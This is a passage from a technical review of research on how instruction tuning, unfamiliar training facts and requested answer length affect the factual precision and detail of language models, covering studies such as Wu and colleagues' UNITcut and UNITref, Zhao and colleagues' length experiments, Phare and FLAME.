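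However, the test covers only facts the model knew before tuning, and learned guessing should matter most for facts it didn't know. A model could remember that Milan is in Italy and still guess a country for every town it has never heard of. The experiment shows that interference causes most of the forgetting in this setting, but it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar examples shape a model's guesses.

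Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector k_x, each possible answer y has a vector u_y, and a matrix W stores the facts. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W k_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of y for an old subject h by about

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

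where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between their vectors, and the model forgets the old fact if "Greece" overtakes "Italy". With M new facts, the risk of forgetting rises with M times the average squared overlap.

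This model ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it fits less well when the number of facts also varies. If the similarities in the table were the relevant overlaps, a million random identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²) should do far more damage than 10,000 name-like places (10,000 × 0.71²), but in the experiments they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and cosine similarity may overstate the relevant overlap.

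Shared wording may also spread the damage to other tasks. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people with birth and death years, universities and degree subjects, and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. They then tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. Learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question, and accuracy fell along with attention. After tuning on a reasoning task with unknown facts, the model lost 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording is not enough to cause damage by itself, though, since Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for name-like places and random identifiers, and the random identifiers did no harm.

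Dang and colleagues found that the mix and order of examples matter too. New facts about a topic such as universities did more harm when the training data contained no known facts about that topic. When known facts made up the last 20% of training, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped less.

### Copying the pattern of detailed answers

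Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied longer written answers. Experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers of tuned Llama-2-7B models and looked for the source of each phrase in the tuning data. For models with all parameters tuned, they traced 87% of 1,000 sampled phrases to training examples about related concepts. For instance, when asked what causes the northern lights, one model listed places to see them, apparently taken from a training example. For models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the experts traced 13.9% of 500 phrases to such examples.

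The 87% figure relies on the experts' judgement, because they looked for a source after finding the error, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish. LoRA is not a reliable safeguard. When Kaplan and colleagues used it until the model had learned about 95% of the new facts, accuracy on old facts still fell to 81–83%. Ghosh and colleagues trained for only three passes, so their LoRA models may have learned less.

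Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of detail by having GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses to keep only what was helpful and factual. They then tuned one model on the original examples and another on the shortened ones. The model tuned on the originals wrote long answers even on subjects it had learned little about, and these answers often began correctly but went on to include false details. GPT-4 rated the answers from the model tuned on shortened examples as more factual and more helpful, although they could lack depth.

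Four experts also compared the two models' answers. When asked who created Superman, the model tuned on short responses named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and gave the year 1938. The other model added a history of Superman cartoons. The experts judged both answers accurate and preferred the longer one, even though it dated the first cartoon to 30 August 1941, about four weeks too early.

Shorter answers are not necessarily more precise. When asked for extinct species of bear, the model tuned on short responses listed eight animals, including the polar bear, and the other model listed more than 25, including a "Northern fur seal". The experts judged both answers completely inaccurate, so the shorter one differed mainly in containing fewer false claims.

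Shortening LIMA's responses removes both familiar and unfamiliar details, so the comparison can't show which kind caused the errors. Later experiments remove only the unfamiliar claims from LIMA and from LFRQA, a collection of long answers. FLAME, a 2024 method, instead trains the model on answers it wrote itself.

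## Fine-tuning experiments that score both properties

Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the factuality and helpfulness of their models' answers. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wu, Ni and colleagues checked each claim in an answer separately and used a separate AI judge to compare how informative the answers were. Their study is the most direct test of whether tuning on full answers makes a model less accurate.

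### Two datasets and two separate scores

The team fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on human-written answers from LIMA and LFRQA. LFRQA covers seven fields, including biomedicine, finance and technology.

| | LIMA | LFRQA |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,022 | 14,016 |
| Examples that only ask for information | 171 | 14,016 |
| Average claims per answer | 44.4 | 8.6 |

Both datasets contain details that a base model may never have learned. For example, one LIMA answer cites a 2009 paper as evidence that glial cells in the brain migrate.

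The team used 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% of LFRQA, each with and without LIMA, which made eight training sets for each model. They trained all of the model's parameters for three passes through each set. They then tested the models on prompts unlike the training data, asking for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 subjects from WildHallucinations, a test that covers fields such as computing and geography.

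To measure factual precision, GPT-4o-mini checked each claim against retrieved text and its own knowledge. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model tuned on LIMA, under instructions to consider relevance, depth and detail and to ignore correctness and length. A model's informativeness score is its percentage of wins plus half its percentage of ties, so the LIMA model would score 50. A score of 22 means that a model usually lost the comparison. It doesn't measure how much information the model's answers contained.

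Telling the judge to ignore correctness keeps the two scores separate, but an invented birthplace then counts as much towards informativeness as a correct one.

### What happened when LIMA was added

The table gives the results for biographies, without and with LIMA in the training data.

| Model | Share of LFRQA | Precision (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 56.5 → 51.0 | 22.1 → 34.7 |
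| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 53.4 → 47.5 | 15.6 → 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 49.2 → 44.3 | 16.8 → 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 50.2 → 46.8 | 15.6 → 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 41.1 → 33.5 | 46.3 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 51.1 → 43.6 | 50.0 → 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 50.6 → 40.9 | 45.3 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 49.6 → 44.6 | 47.5 → 36.3 |

Precision fell in every row. It also fell in all eight comparisons on WildHallucinations, by 0.7 to 7.4 points, while informativeness rose in all eight.

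The Llama results look like a trade of accuracy for detail, but Qwen's biographies lost accuracy without becoming more detailed. After fine-tuning on LIMA, they were 5 to 10 points less accurate, and the judge also rated them less informative in three of the four cases.

Llama's accuracy also fell without long training answers. When Wu and colleagues raised the share of LFRQA from 10% to 100% without adding LIMA, Llama's precision fell from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHallucinations, and its informativeness fell too. LFRQA's answers are short, so more training on them may have taught Llama to write less while also exposing it to more unfamiliar facts. Qwen's precision did not decline in this way, and Wu and colleagues suggest that more of the facts in the same data are unfamiliar to weaker models. That is plausible, but the two models also have different developers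 and pretraining data.

Adding LIMA changes the amount of training as well as its content. Adding it to 10% of LFRQA raises the number of examples from about 1,400 to 2,400, and LIMA then supplies roughly four-fifths of the response text. Adding it to all of LFRQA raises the number of examples by only 7%, yet precision on biographies still fell by 3.3 points for Llama and 5.0 for Qwen. The number of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The comparison can't show which feature of LIMA was responsible, because its answers are longer than LFRQA's and most of its prompts are for different kinds of tasks, such as creative writing, mathematics and coding.

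The team also did not report how many claims the test answers contained. Suppose fine-tuning on LIMA raised the average number of claims in Llama's biographies from 20 to 30. At the measured precision of 56.5% before and 51.0% after, true claims would rise from about 11 to 15 and false ones from about 9 to 15. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether this happened.

Small differences in informativeness deserve little weight. The paper reports WildHallucinations results for the same Llama models in two tables, with identical precision figures but informativeness scores that differ by up to 3.8 points. With 70% of LFRQA, adding LIMA raises informativeness from 19.7 to 26.4 in one table but leaves it unchanged at 22.6 in the other.

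### Estimating which claims are unfamiliar

To test whether unfamiliar facts caused the errors, Wu and colleagues had to identify those facts in the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues had sorted facts by asking the base model about each one many times. Wu and colleagues used a method that requires less computation, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which estimates how likely the base model would be to write the same claim.

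The method goes through a claim token by token. At each position it takes the base model's most likely alternatives to the token x that the answer contains. A second language model then sorts the alternatives. Some keep the claim's meaning (call this set M), some contradict it (set C), and the method ignores the rest. The score for the token is

CCP(x) = Σ_M P / (Σ_M P + Σ_C P),

where P is the probability that the base model gives each alternative. The uncertainty of the whole claim is

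U = 1 − ∏ CCP(x),

with the product running over all its tokens.

Suppose a training answer states that Paris has 2 million inhabitants. Where the number appears, the base model might assign a probability of 50% to "2", 10% to "two", 20% to "3" and 20% to words that would start a different kind of statement. The token's score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25.

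The team pooled the scores of all claims in a dataset and called a claim uncertain if its score was above the 75th percentile. This rule always marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain, so a strong model would lose as many claims as a weak one, including some well within its knowledge. The team chose this cut-off for simplicity and notes that others are possible.

The score also tends to make wordy claims look less familiar than brief ones, because it multiplies over tokens. Ten tokens that each score 0.95 give an uncertainty of 0.40. The score works poorly outside factual questions too. If a solution makes a mistake in its first step and then reasons correctly from it, the second step may look certain although its result is wrong. The team therefore applied the score only to examples that ask for information, which left just 171 from LIMA.

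By this measure, LIMA's claims were more familiar to the model than LFRQA's. The median claim had a CCP product of about 0.22 in LIMA's information-seeking examples and 0.05 in LFRQA, assuming the paper's negative scores are these products with a minus sign. LIMA still lowered precision whenever the team added it. One possible reason is that its answers contain about five times as many claims as LFRQA's. A model could learn from them to keep adding details after its knowledge runs out, even if most of the details in the examples were familiar to it. The comparison of familiarity is rough, though, because a long answer gives the model more context for predicting later claims.

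### Removing the unfamiliar claims

The team's first remedy, UNITcut, removes the uncertain claims from the training answers. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the remaining claims, in their original order, and writes a new answer with all of those claims and no others. If every claim was uncertain, the new answer should be an apology that gives no information. The team then tunes the base model on the new answers.

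These are the results with all of LFRQA, before and after the cut.

| Training data | Precision, biographies (%) | Informativeness, biographies | Precision, WildHallucinations (%) | Informativeness, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 80.6 → 83.1 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
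| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 79.8 → 83.0 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

Across all the training sets and both tests, precision rose in all 32 comparisons, by 1.1 to 20.9 points. Informativeness fell in all 16 of Llama's comparisons but rose in 11 of Qwen's 16. So higher precision does not have to come with less detail, although the scores are noisy enough that some of Qwen's smaller gains may be due to chance.

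Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning on unfamiliar knowledge always reduces truthfulness. The results are very consistent, but the 32 comparisons use only two base models and overlapping training data, so they are not independent.

Besides changing how familiar the training answers are to the model, UNITcut shortens them, replaces human prose with GPT-4o's, and turns some answers into apologies. Any of these changes could make a model more careful. The experiments lack a control in which GPT-4o rewrites answers with a random quarter of their claims removed, which would have shown how much the choice of which claims to remove mattered.

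At least some of the gain in precision did not come from writing less. When Llama was trained on 40% of LFRQA alone, it had a precision of 53.4% and an informativeness of 15.6 on biographies. When it was trained on the same share of LFRQA plus LIMA, with the uncertain claims removed, its precision rose to 63.5% and its informativeness stayed about the same, at 15.8. On WildHallucinations, the same change raised precision by 6 points but lowered informativeness slightly.

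### Counting the claims that disappear

Llama's lower informativeness score is hard to interpret because the judge did not check whether answers were true. The tuned model's score would fall whether it stopped giving invented dates or correct ones.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested UNITcut independently in *Stick to What You Know* and counted the claims. They ran the original team's code on Qwen 3 4B, a smaller and newer model, with 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used the same two tests. The number of unsupported claims in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

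| Test | Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Standard | 36.0 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Biographies | UNITcut | 45.1 | 5,043 | 6,140 |
| WildHallucinations | Standard | 76.6 | 8,059 | 2,460 |
| WildHallucinations | UNITcut | 81.2 | 8,111 | 1,880 |

With UNITcut, the model made almost exactly as many supported claims as without it, but about a third fewer unsupported claims on biographies and a quarter fewer on WildHallucinations. It refused at most four of the 500 prompts in either test, with or without UNITcut, so refusals don't explain the gain. Its average score on four general tests, including coding and school maths, fell from 69.8 to 68.5.

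This result is much better than expected from Llama's drop in informativeness. The details Llama dropped might also have been mostly false, but nobody can tell without claim counts for Llama. Even after UNITcut, the average biography from Qwen 3 4B contained about 12 unsupported claims and only 10 supported ones.

Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the missing control. They tested the base model's knowledge of each factual claim by asking five differently worded questions about it and collecting two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. They built three training sets in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. The sets used the same prompts, and each contained 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

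| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Precision, biographies (%) | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies | Precision, WildHallucinations (%) | Refusals, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8 | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7 | 97 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5 | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7 | 45 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0 | 22 |

The model trained only on known claims was the most precise, even though its training answers contained the most claims. Shorter training answers therefore can't explain its precision. This is good evidence that the familiarity of the claims matters separately from their number.

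Part of the gain in precision comes from the model declining to write some biographies. The most precise model declined 214 of the 500, and precision covers only the ones it wrote. If it declined mainly for obscure people, its remaining subjects were easier. It also produced far fewer supported claims in total than the model trained on an equal mix, although it averaged slightly more per biography written, about 9.4 compared with 8.8.

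All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained on the first set refused often. In that set, every ordinary answer used only what the model knew, so a lack of knowledge was a useful sign that it should refuse. In the other two, many ordinary answers contained unfamiliar facts, which made the sign much weaker. This matches Kang and colleagues' results with "I don't know" labels.

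On these data, precision was about as low when half the claims in the training set were familiar as when none were, so the loss of precision does not seem to grow steadily with the proportion of unfamiliar claims.

### Keeping the answer and listing the doubts

Wu and colleagues designed a second method, UNITref, for developers who don't want to lose any detail. It leaves the training answer intact and adds a section listing the claims that CCP marks as uncertain. If no claim is uncertain, the section expresses confidence in the answer. If more than ten are, it warns that the model is unsure about most of the answer. The tuned model should then answer new questions in full and list the claims it marks as uncertain afterwards, so that users know which ones to check.

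The answers themselves changed little on average. Without the added section, neither precision nor informativeness differed significantly from standard tuning, though individual models' scores changed by as much as 7.7 points in precision and 11.5 in informativeness.

The lists were much less useful than they look. The team measured them by balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages:

½ × (share of false claims flagged + share of true claims left unflagged).

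UNITref scored between 50.5% and 55.4% across the 16 training sets and two tests in the main comparison, while a model that flags claims at random scores 50%. A score of 54% could mean, for instance, that the model flags 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones. In a biography with 10 true claims and 10 false ones, it would flag about five claims, three of them false, and leave the other seven false claims unflagged.

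The paper's appendix reverses this formula, so that it rewards a model for flagging true claims and leaving false ones unflagged. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since the main text describes the measure as above. If the scores had been computed with the reversed formula, those above 50% would mean that the flags were worse than random.

The models did better at predicting the CCP labels, with balanced accuracy between 56.9% and 72.1%, so they had learned to some extent where the score would be high. The larger problem is that CCP itself is a poor guide to error. The team calculated CCP directly for every claim in the test answers and searched for the cut-off that best separated true claims from false ones. Even with the best cut-off, balanced accuracy exceeded 65% in only three of 36 comparisons and peaked at 66.1%.

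A model can be confident in a false claim, so no measure of its uncertainty would identify every error. Choosing the best cut-off also required knowing which claims were true, which a developer would not know in advance. UNITref may, in a limited sense, make a model's uncertainty more visible, but a user who checked only the listed claims would miss most of the errors.

UNITcut may have succeeded where UNITref was weak, although both depend on the same score, because UNITcut can tolerate errors on individual claims. It only has to make the training data more familiar on average, and the resulting model may then become more selective in general. UNITref requires the model to be right about individual claims in every new answer.

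### Experiments with different results

Other tuning experiments have found that truthfulness rises, or at least does not fall. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues steered a large base model without training it. They took a small tuned model and its untuned version, and added the difference between their next-token scores to those of the large model:

s = s_large + α(s_tuned − s_untuned).

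The weight α sets how strongly the small model's tuning affects the large one. On TruthfulQA, raising α made answers more truthful but eventually less informative. LIMA had the opposite effect on Llama's biographies, making them more detailed but less accurate.

The tests reward different behaviour. A model can raise its truth score on TruthfulQA by giving cautious, uninformative answers, but a biography calls for many specific details. The tuning also differed, since Meta had trained the small model, Llama-2-chat, further on people's preferences, while Wu and colleagues used only examples of good answers. Chen and colleagues found that even LIMA's data raised TruthfulQA scores.

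*FANNO* (2024), a method for generating instruction data with open models, produced another apparent exception, in which errors in the training answers did not lower the tuned model's TruthfulQA score. This does not establish that true but unfamiliar answers are harmless, because falsehood and unfamiliarity are separate properties. A false claim may teach the base model nothing new if it repeats a common mistake the model already makes, while an accurate claim about glial cells may be completely new to it. UNITcut selects claims by familiarity, without checking whether they are true. TruthfulQA would also miss most of the damage that Wu and colleagues measured, because it does not ask for long descriptions of obscure people.

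Cohen and colleagues improved both properties at once, but their reward penalised wrong answers, and LIMA's examples contain no such penalty.

A similar conflict appears when the user supplies a text containing the facts. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that tuning LLaMA-7B to follow open-ended instructions made it less faithful to such texts. It also found that training Vicuna-7B, which was already tuned on instructions, to stay close to a supplied text made it worse at following instructions. Models may learn from instruction data to answer freely from memory. This explanation is more likely here than unfamiliar facts, because the model can read the facts it needs. These results aren't evidence on factual precision, because a true answer can be unfaithful to the text.

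## Experiments that change only the length of the answer

Adding LIMA to the training data gave the models longer examples, but it also changed the examples' content and style. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can ask the same model for shorter or longer answers.

Comparing different models would not isolate the effect of length, because better models may also write more. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. It attributes this to the models' ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words, compared with about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the extra length was headings, background and explanations of uncontested points.

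### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

Their checker, BAFE, splits an answer into atomic claims and compares each with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, BAFE runs one Google search and checks the claim against the results. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error. On 786 claims, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore.

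Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

BAFE's labels differed from the annotators' labels on about 11% of claims, which is more than the error rate it measured for GPT-4o. Mistakes equally common at every length would not produce a downward trend. But longer answers probably contain more obscure details, so some of the four-point fall may come from true claims that BAFE could not confirm.

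### What the added words contain

The fall of four points is averaged over the whole answer, so it understates how much less accurate the added text is. The table shows the implied figures for that text, assuming that GPT-4o wrote the requested number of words and made 20 claims per 100 words at every length. The figure of 20 is illustrative and doesn't affect the percentages.

| | 100 words | 500 words | Difference |
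|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| True claims | 18.9 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| False claims | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Precision (%) | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |

The longer biography has about 4.8 times as many true claims and 8.6 times as many false ones. On the other subjects, the longer text would have 4.9 times as many true claims and 8.2 times as many false ones, and the added text would be about 96.6% correct.

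The two biographies would have nearly the same F1@20, 0.945 for the short one and 0.950 for the long one. With a larger K, the long one would score much higher.

If the same calculation is done in steps, the second 100 words would be about 89.9% correct and the next 300 about 89.4%. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy would then come soon after the opening. GPT-4o's opening sentences were indeed more reliable in a later test, where 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 90.8% in the rest of the biography.

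GPT-4o wrote each answer from scratch, so these figures don't exactly describe text added to the end of the short answer. Details sometimes changed between the two versions. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated his term as Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version gave the year as 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error.

### Why precision falls

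Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on biographies. An early error might lead to others, a long text might make it harder for the model to stay accurate, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

To see whether errors spread, they labelled each claim in an answer 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated how strongly each label was related to the label k claims later:

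r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)².

Here x_t is the label of claim t and x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that answer. A value near 1 means that errors cluster strongly, and 0 means no relation. The value for neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was close to zero for claims further apart.

They also planted an error in each biography and had the model continue from there. For example, GPT-4o's biography of Harrison Ford began by correctly giving his birth date as 13 July 1942, and they changed it to 14 July 1943.

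| Part of the biography | Original opening (%) | False opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1 | 83.0 |
| Second sentence | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The planted errors had almost no effect on later claims. However, a wrong birth date is a mild test, because little else in an actor's biography depends on it. Giving the wrong profession in the opening might cause more errors later.

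To test the effect of a long text, the team asked for a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career, and scored only the career section. Its precision stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8% however long the first section was. The first sections were at most about 500 words long, so the result is only weak evidence about reports of many pages.

The third test compared two ways of writing 800 words about a person. In one, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on the person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers that both covered the two topics, with 200 words per topic, in opposite orders. Precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. When personal life replaced career, precision was 82.5% with one topic and 85.4% with two. Every answer was about 400 words long, so the gain came from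 writing less about each topic.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that precision falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned well, as in the earlier example of the minor politician. They call this "facts exhaustion". This explanation fits the low scores for early and personal life, which are often poorly documented. The evidence is indirect, because the team could not inspect which facts GPT-4o had learned. If the stepwise calculation above is roughly right, the model does not run out of facts entirely within 500 words, but moves quickly from basic facts to details, about nine in ten of which are correct.

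*Know When To Stop* (2024) found that Llama 2 models tended to state correct facts first and wrong ones later, so stopping generation early made their texts more accurate. A more complex method, which resampled and reranked the text during generation, improved accuracy by almost 10% without shortening the text.

Models also add unsupported details when they work from a short text. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the edited version contained on average 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts. For most models, the share of grounded facts was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short replies than for long ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash's share stayed between 90% and 95% at every length, so a model can expand a short text without inventing much.

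### Evidence that seems to disagree

Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, as finding that longer descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. That study tested models that describe images. These models can refer back to the picture for each new detail, whereas GPT-4o had to recall facts about a person from memory, so the two results don't really conflict.

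A more serious conflict comes from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. The researchers asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for five facts about each of 600 subjects, first in separate questions and then all in one question. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. Running out of known facts can't explain this, because the models had to supply the same facts both times.

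In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of that fall may be because later questions were harder. Accuracy also rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors.

The runs of errors could also reflect how obscure some subjects were, since half came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones. A model that has just made three mistakes is probably writing about an obscure subject and would likely get the next fact wrong anyway. Zhao and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by comparing each claim with the average for its own answer, and it shows only a weak link between neighbouring errors. Even so, the gap between separate and combined questions suggests that small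 models recall a fact less reliably when answering several questions at once.

### When a brief answer leaves out the correction

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that asking for short answers can make a model less reliable. They tested 17 models on questions drawn from satirical news and misleading online posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

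Each model gave about 430 answers under neutral instructions and 446 under instructions to be brief, such as answering "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting false premises when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. Six showed no significant change, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max. GPT-4o was among the 11, even though it wrote more accurate biographies when they were short.

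In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a post from Giskard, the company behind Phare, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal usually needs a longer explanation, so a model told to be concise must either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful. This is plausible, but lack of space can't be the whole reason. The AI judges accepted any answer that denied the event or said the model was not aware of it, and a denial can be as short as "There was no such plan."

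The models may instead treat a request for a few words as a request for the name of a country. Other kinds of request can have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) places false claims inside ordinary tasks, such as analysing why Bitcoin passed $200,000 in 2024, and reports that routine requests suppress corrections. In both cases, the most direct response to the user's request is false.

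The effect of brevity therefore depends on what the model would leave out. When a user asks for a biography, the model can select which facts to include, and a short limit lets it omit those to which it assigns the lowest confidence. When a question assumes something false, the model has to add a correction that the user did not ask for, and an instruction to be brief makes it less likely to do so.

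### Brevity on problems with one right answer

A tight word limit can also help when a model makes mistakes in a long explanation. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in maths, science, reading and commonsense reasoning. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of them. Hakim then asked three small and four large models to solve those 115 problems again under different limits, such as fewer than 50 words for a maths problem.

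With the length limits, the large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1. The median length of the large models' answers dropped from 197 tokens to 78. On reading questions, however, shorter answers did not narrow the gap between small and large models. When the models had to give only the final answer, accuracy fell for both sizes, which suggests they needed some written reasoning.

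The size of the gain is misleading, because Hakim selected the problems on which large models had done badly. Almost any change to the prompt could correct some of those wrong answers, and Hakim did not test whether brevity would have made answers worse on the other 1,370 problems. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the paper's own threshold of 70 billion. The results concern final answers to set problems, so they don't show how brevity affects the share of true claims in a factual description.

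### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

Models can also give longer answers because they are uncertain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose. The average share of verbose answers ranged from 14% to 74% across the models.

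Some of these answers were vague. A model replied "very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries. Other answers listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Models also repeated the question or added unrequested details.

Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. Concise answers scored 12 points higher on average than verbose ones, even though recall should favour verbose answers, which have more chances to include the right word. Verbose answers sometimes scored higher, as with Claude 3 Haiku on one set of questions, where they led by 9 points. In the four models tested for uncertainty, longer answers went with greater uncertainty.

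This experiment did not vary length, so it can't show that extra words cause errors. A hard question could make a model both wordy and wrong, and cutting the answer to three words would not supply the missing knowledge. Verbosity is more useful as a sign that an answer may be wrong. When the team passed Mistral-7B's verbose answers on to GPT-4o, 16.6% of the final answers on one set of questions were verbose, compared with 63.8% for Mistral alone and 31.8% for GPT-4o alone.

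### Tests on newer models

Zhao and colleagues' length comparison covers only GPT-4o, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. *HalluHard* (2026) varied how much models reasoned before answering. Reasoning models hallucinated less than models without reasoning, but more reasoning effort did not consistently reduce hallucinations further. Models with stronger reasoning also tended to write longer, more detailed answers. The additional claims in longer answers could offset some of the benefit of better reasoning, but reasoning and answer length changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

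Models also still have difficulty with false premises. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims stated directly, but had no statistical advantage when a question assumed the claim. The update included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but did not report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on prompts containing hallucinated material. Successful corrections were still relatively rare, although larger models made more of them. Current models may therefore still need enough space in the answer, or an explicit instruction, to challenge a false premise, but these tests did not vary answer length.

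## Training for accuracy and detail together

Limiting an answer's length removes some false claims, but it also removes true ones. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to train models to be both accurate and detailed, and most report success on their own tests. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods, and their results were much less encouraging.

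### Training a model on its own answers

An obvious remedy is to tune a model on more accurate text. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began with a small test of this. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and tested both copies on 183 other people, without documents.

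They also trained copies of the model with DPO on pairs of biographies. In one version, the preferred biography was always the retrieval-based one. In the other, the model generated both biographies without retrieval, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
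| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by accuracy | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-based biographies were far more accurate, yet training on them made the model less accurate. The difference was small for ordinary tuning but very large for DPO. The base model wrote slightly fewer claims with documents than without them, so longer examples can't explain the difference. But after DPO, the model wrote about 48 claims per biography, up from 36, and nearly three-quarters of them were unsupported. It had apparently learned to write as if it had documents to consult. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar training examples shape how a model responds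 when it lacks knowledge.

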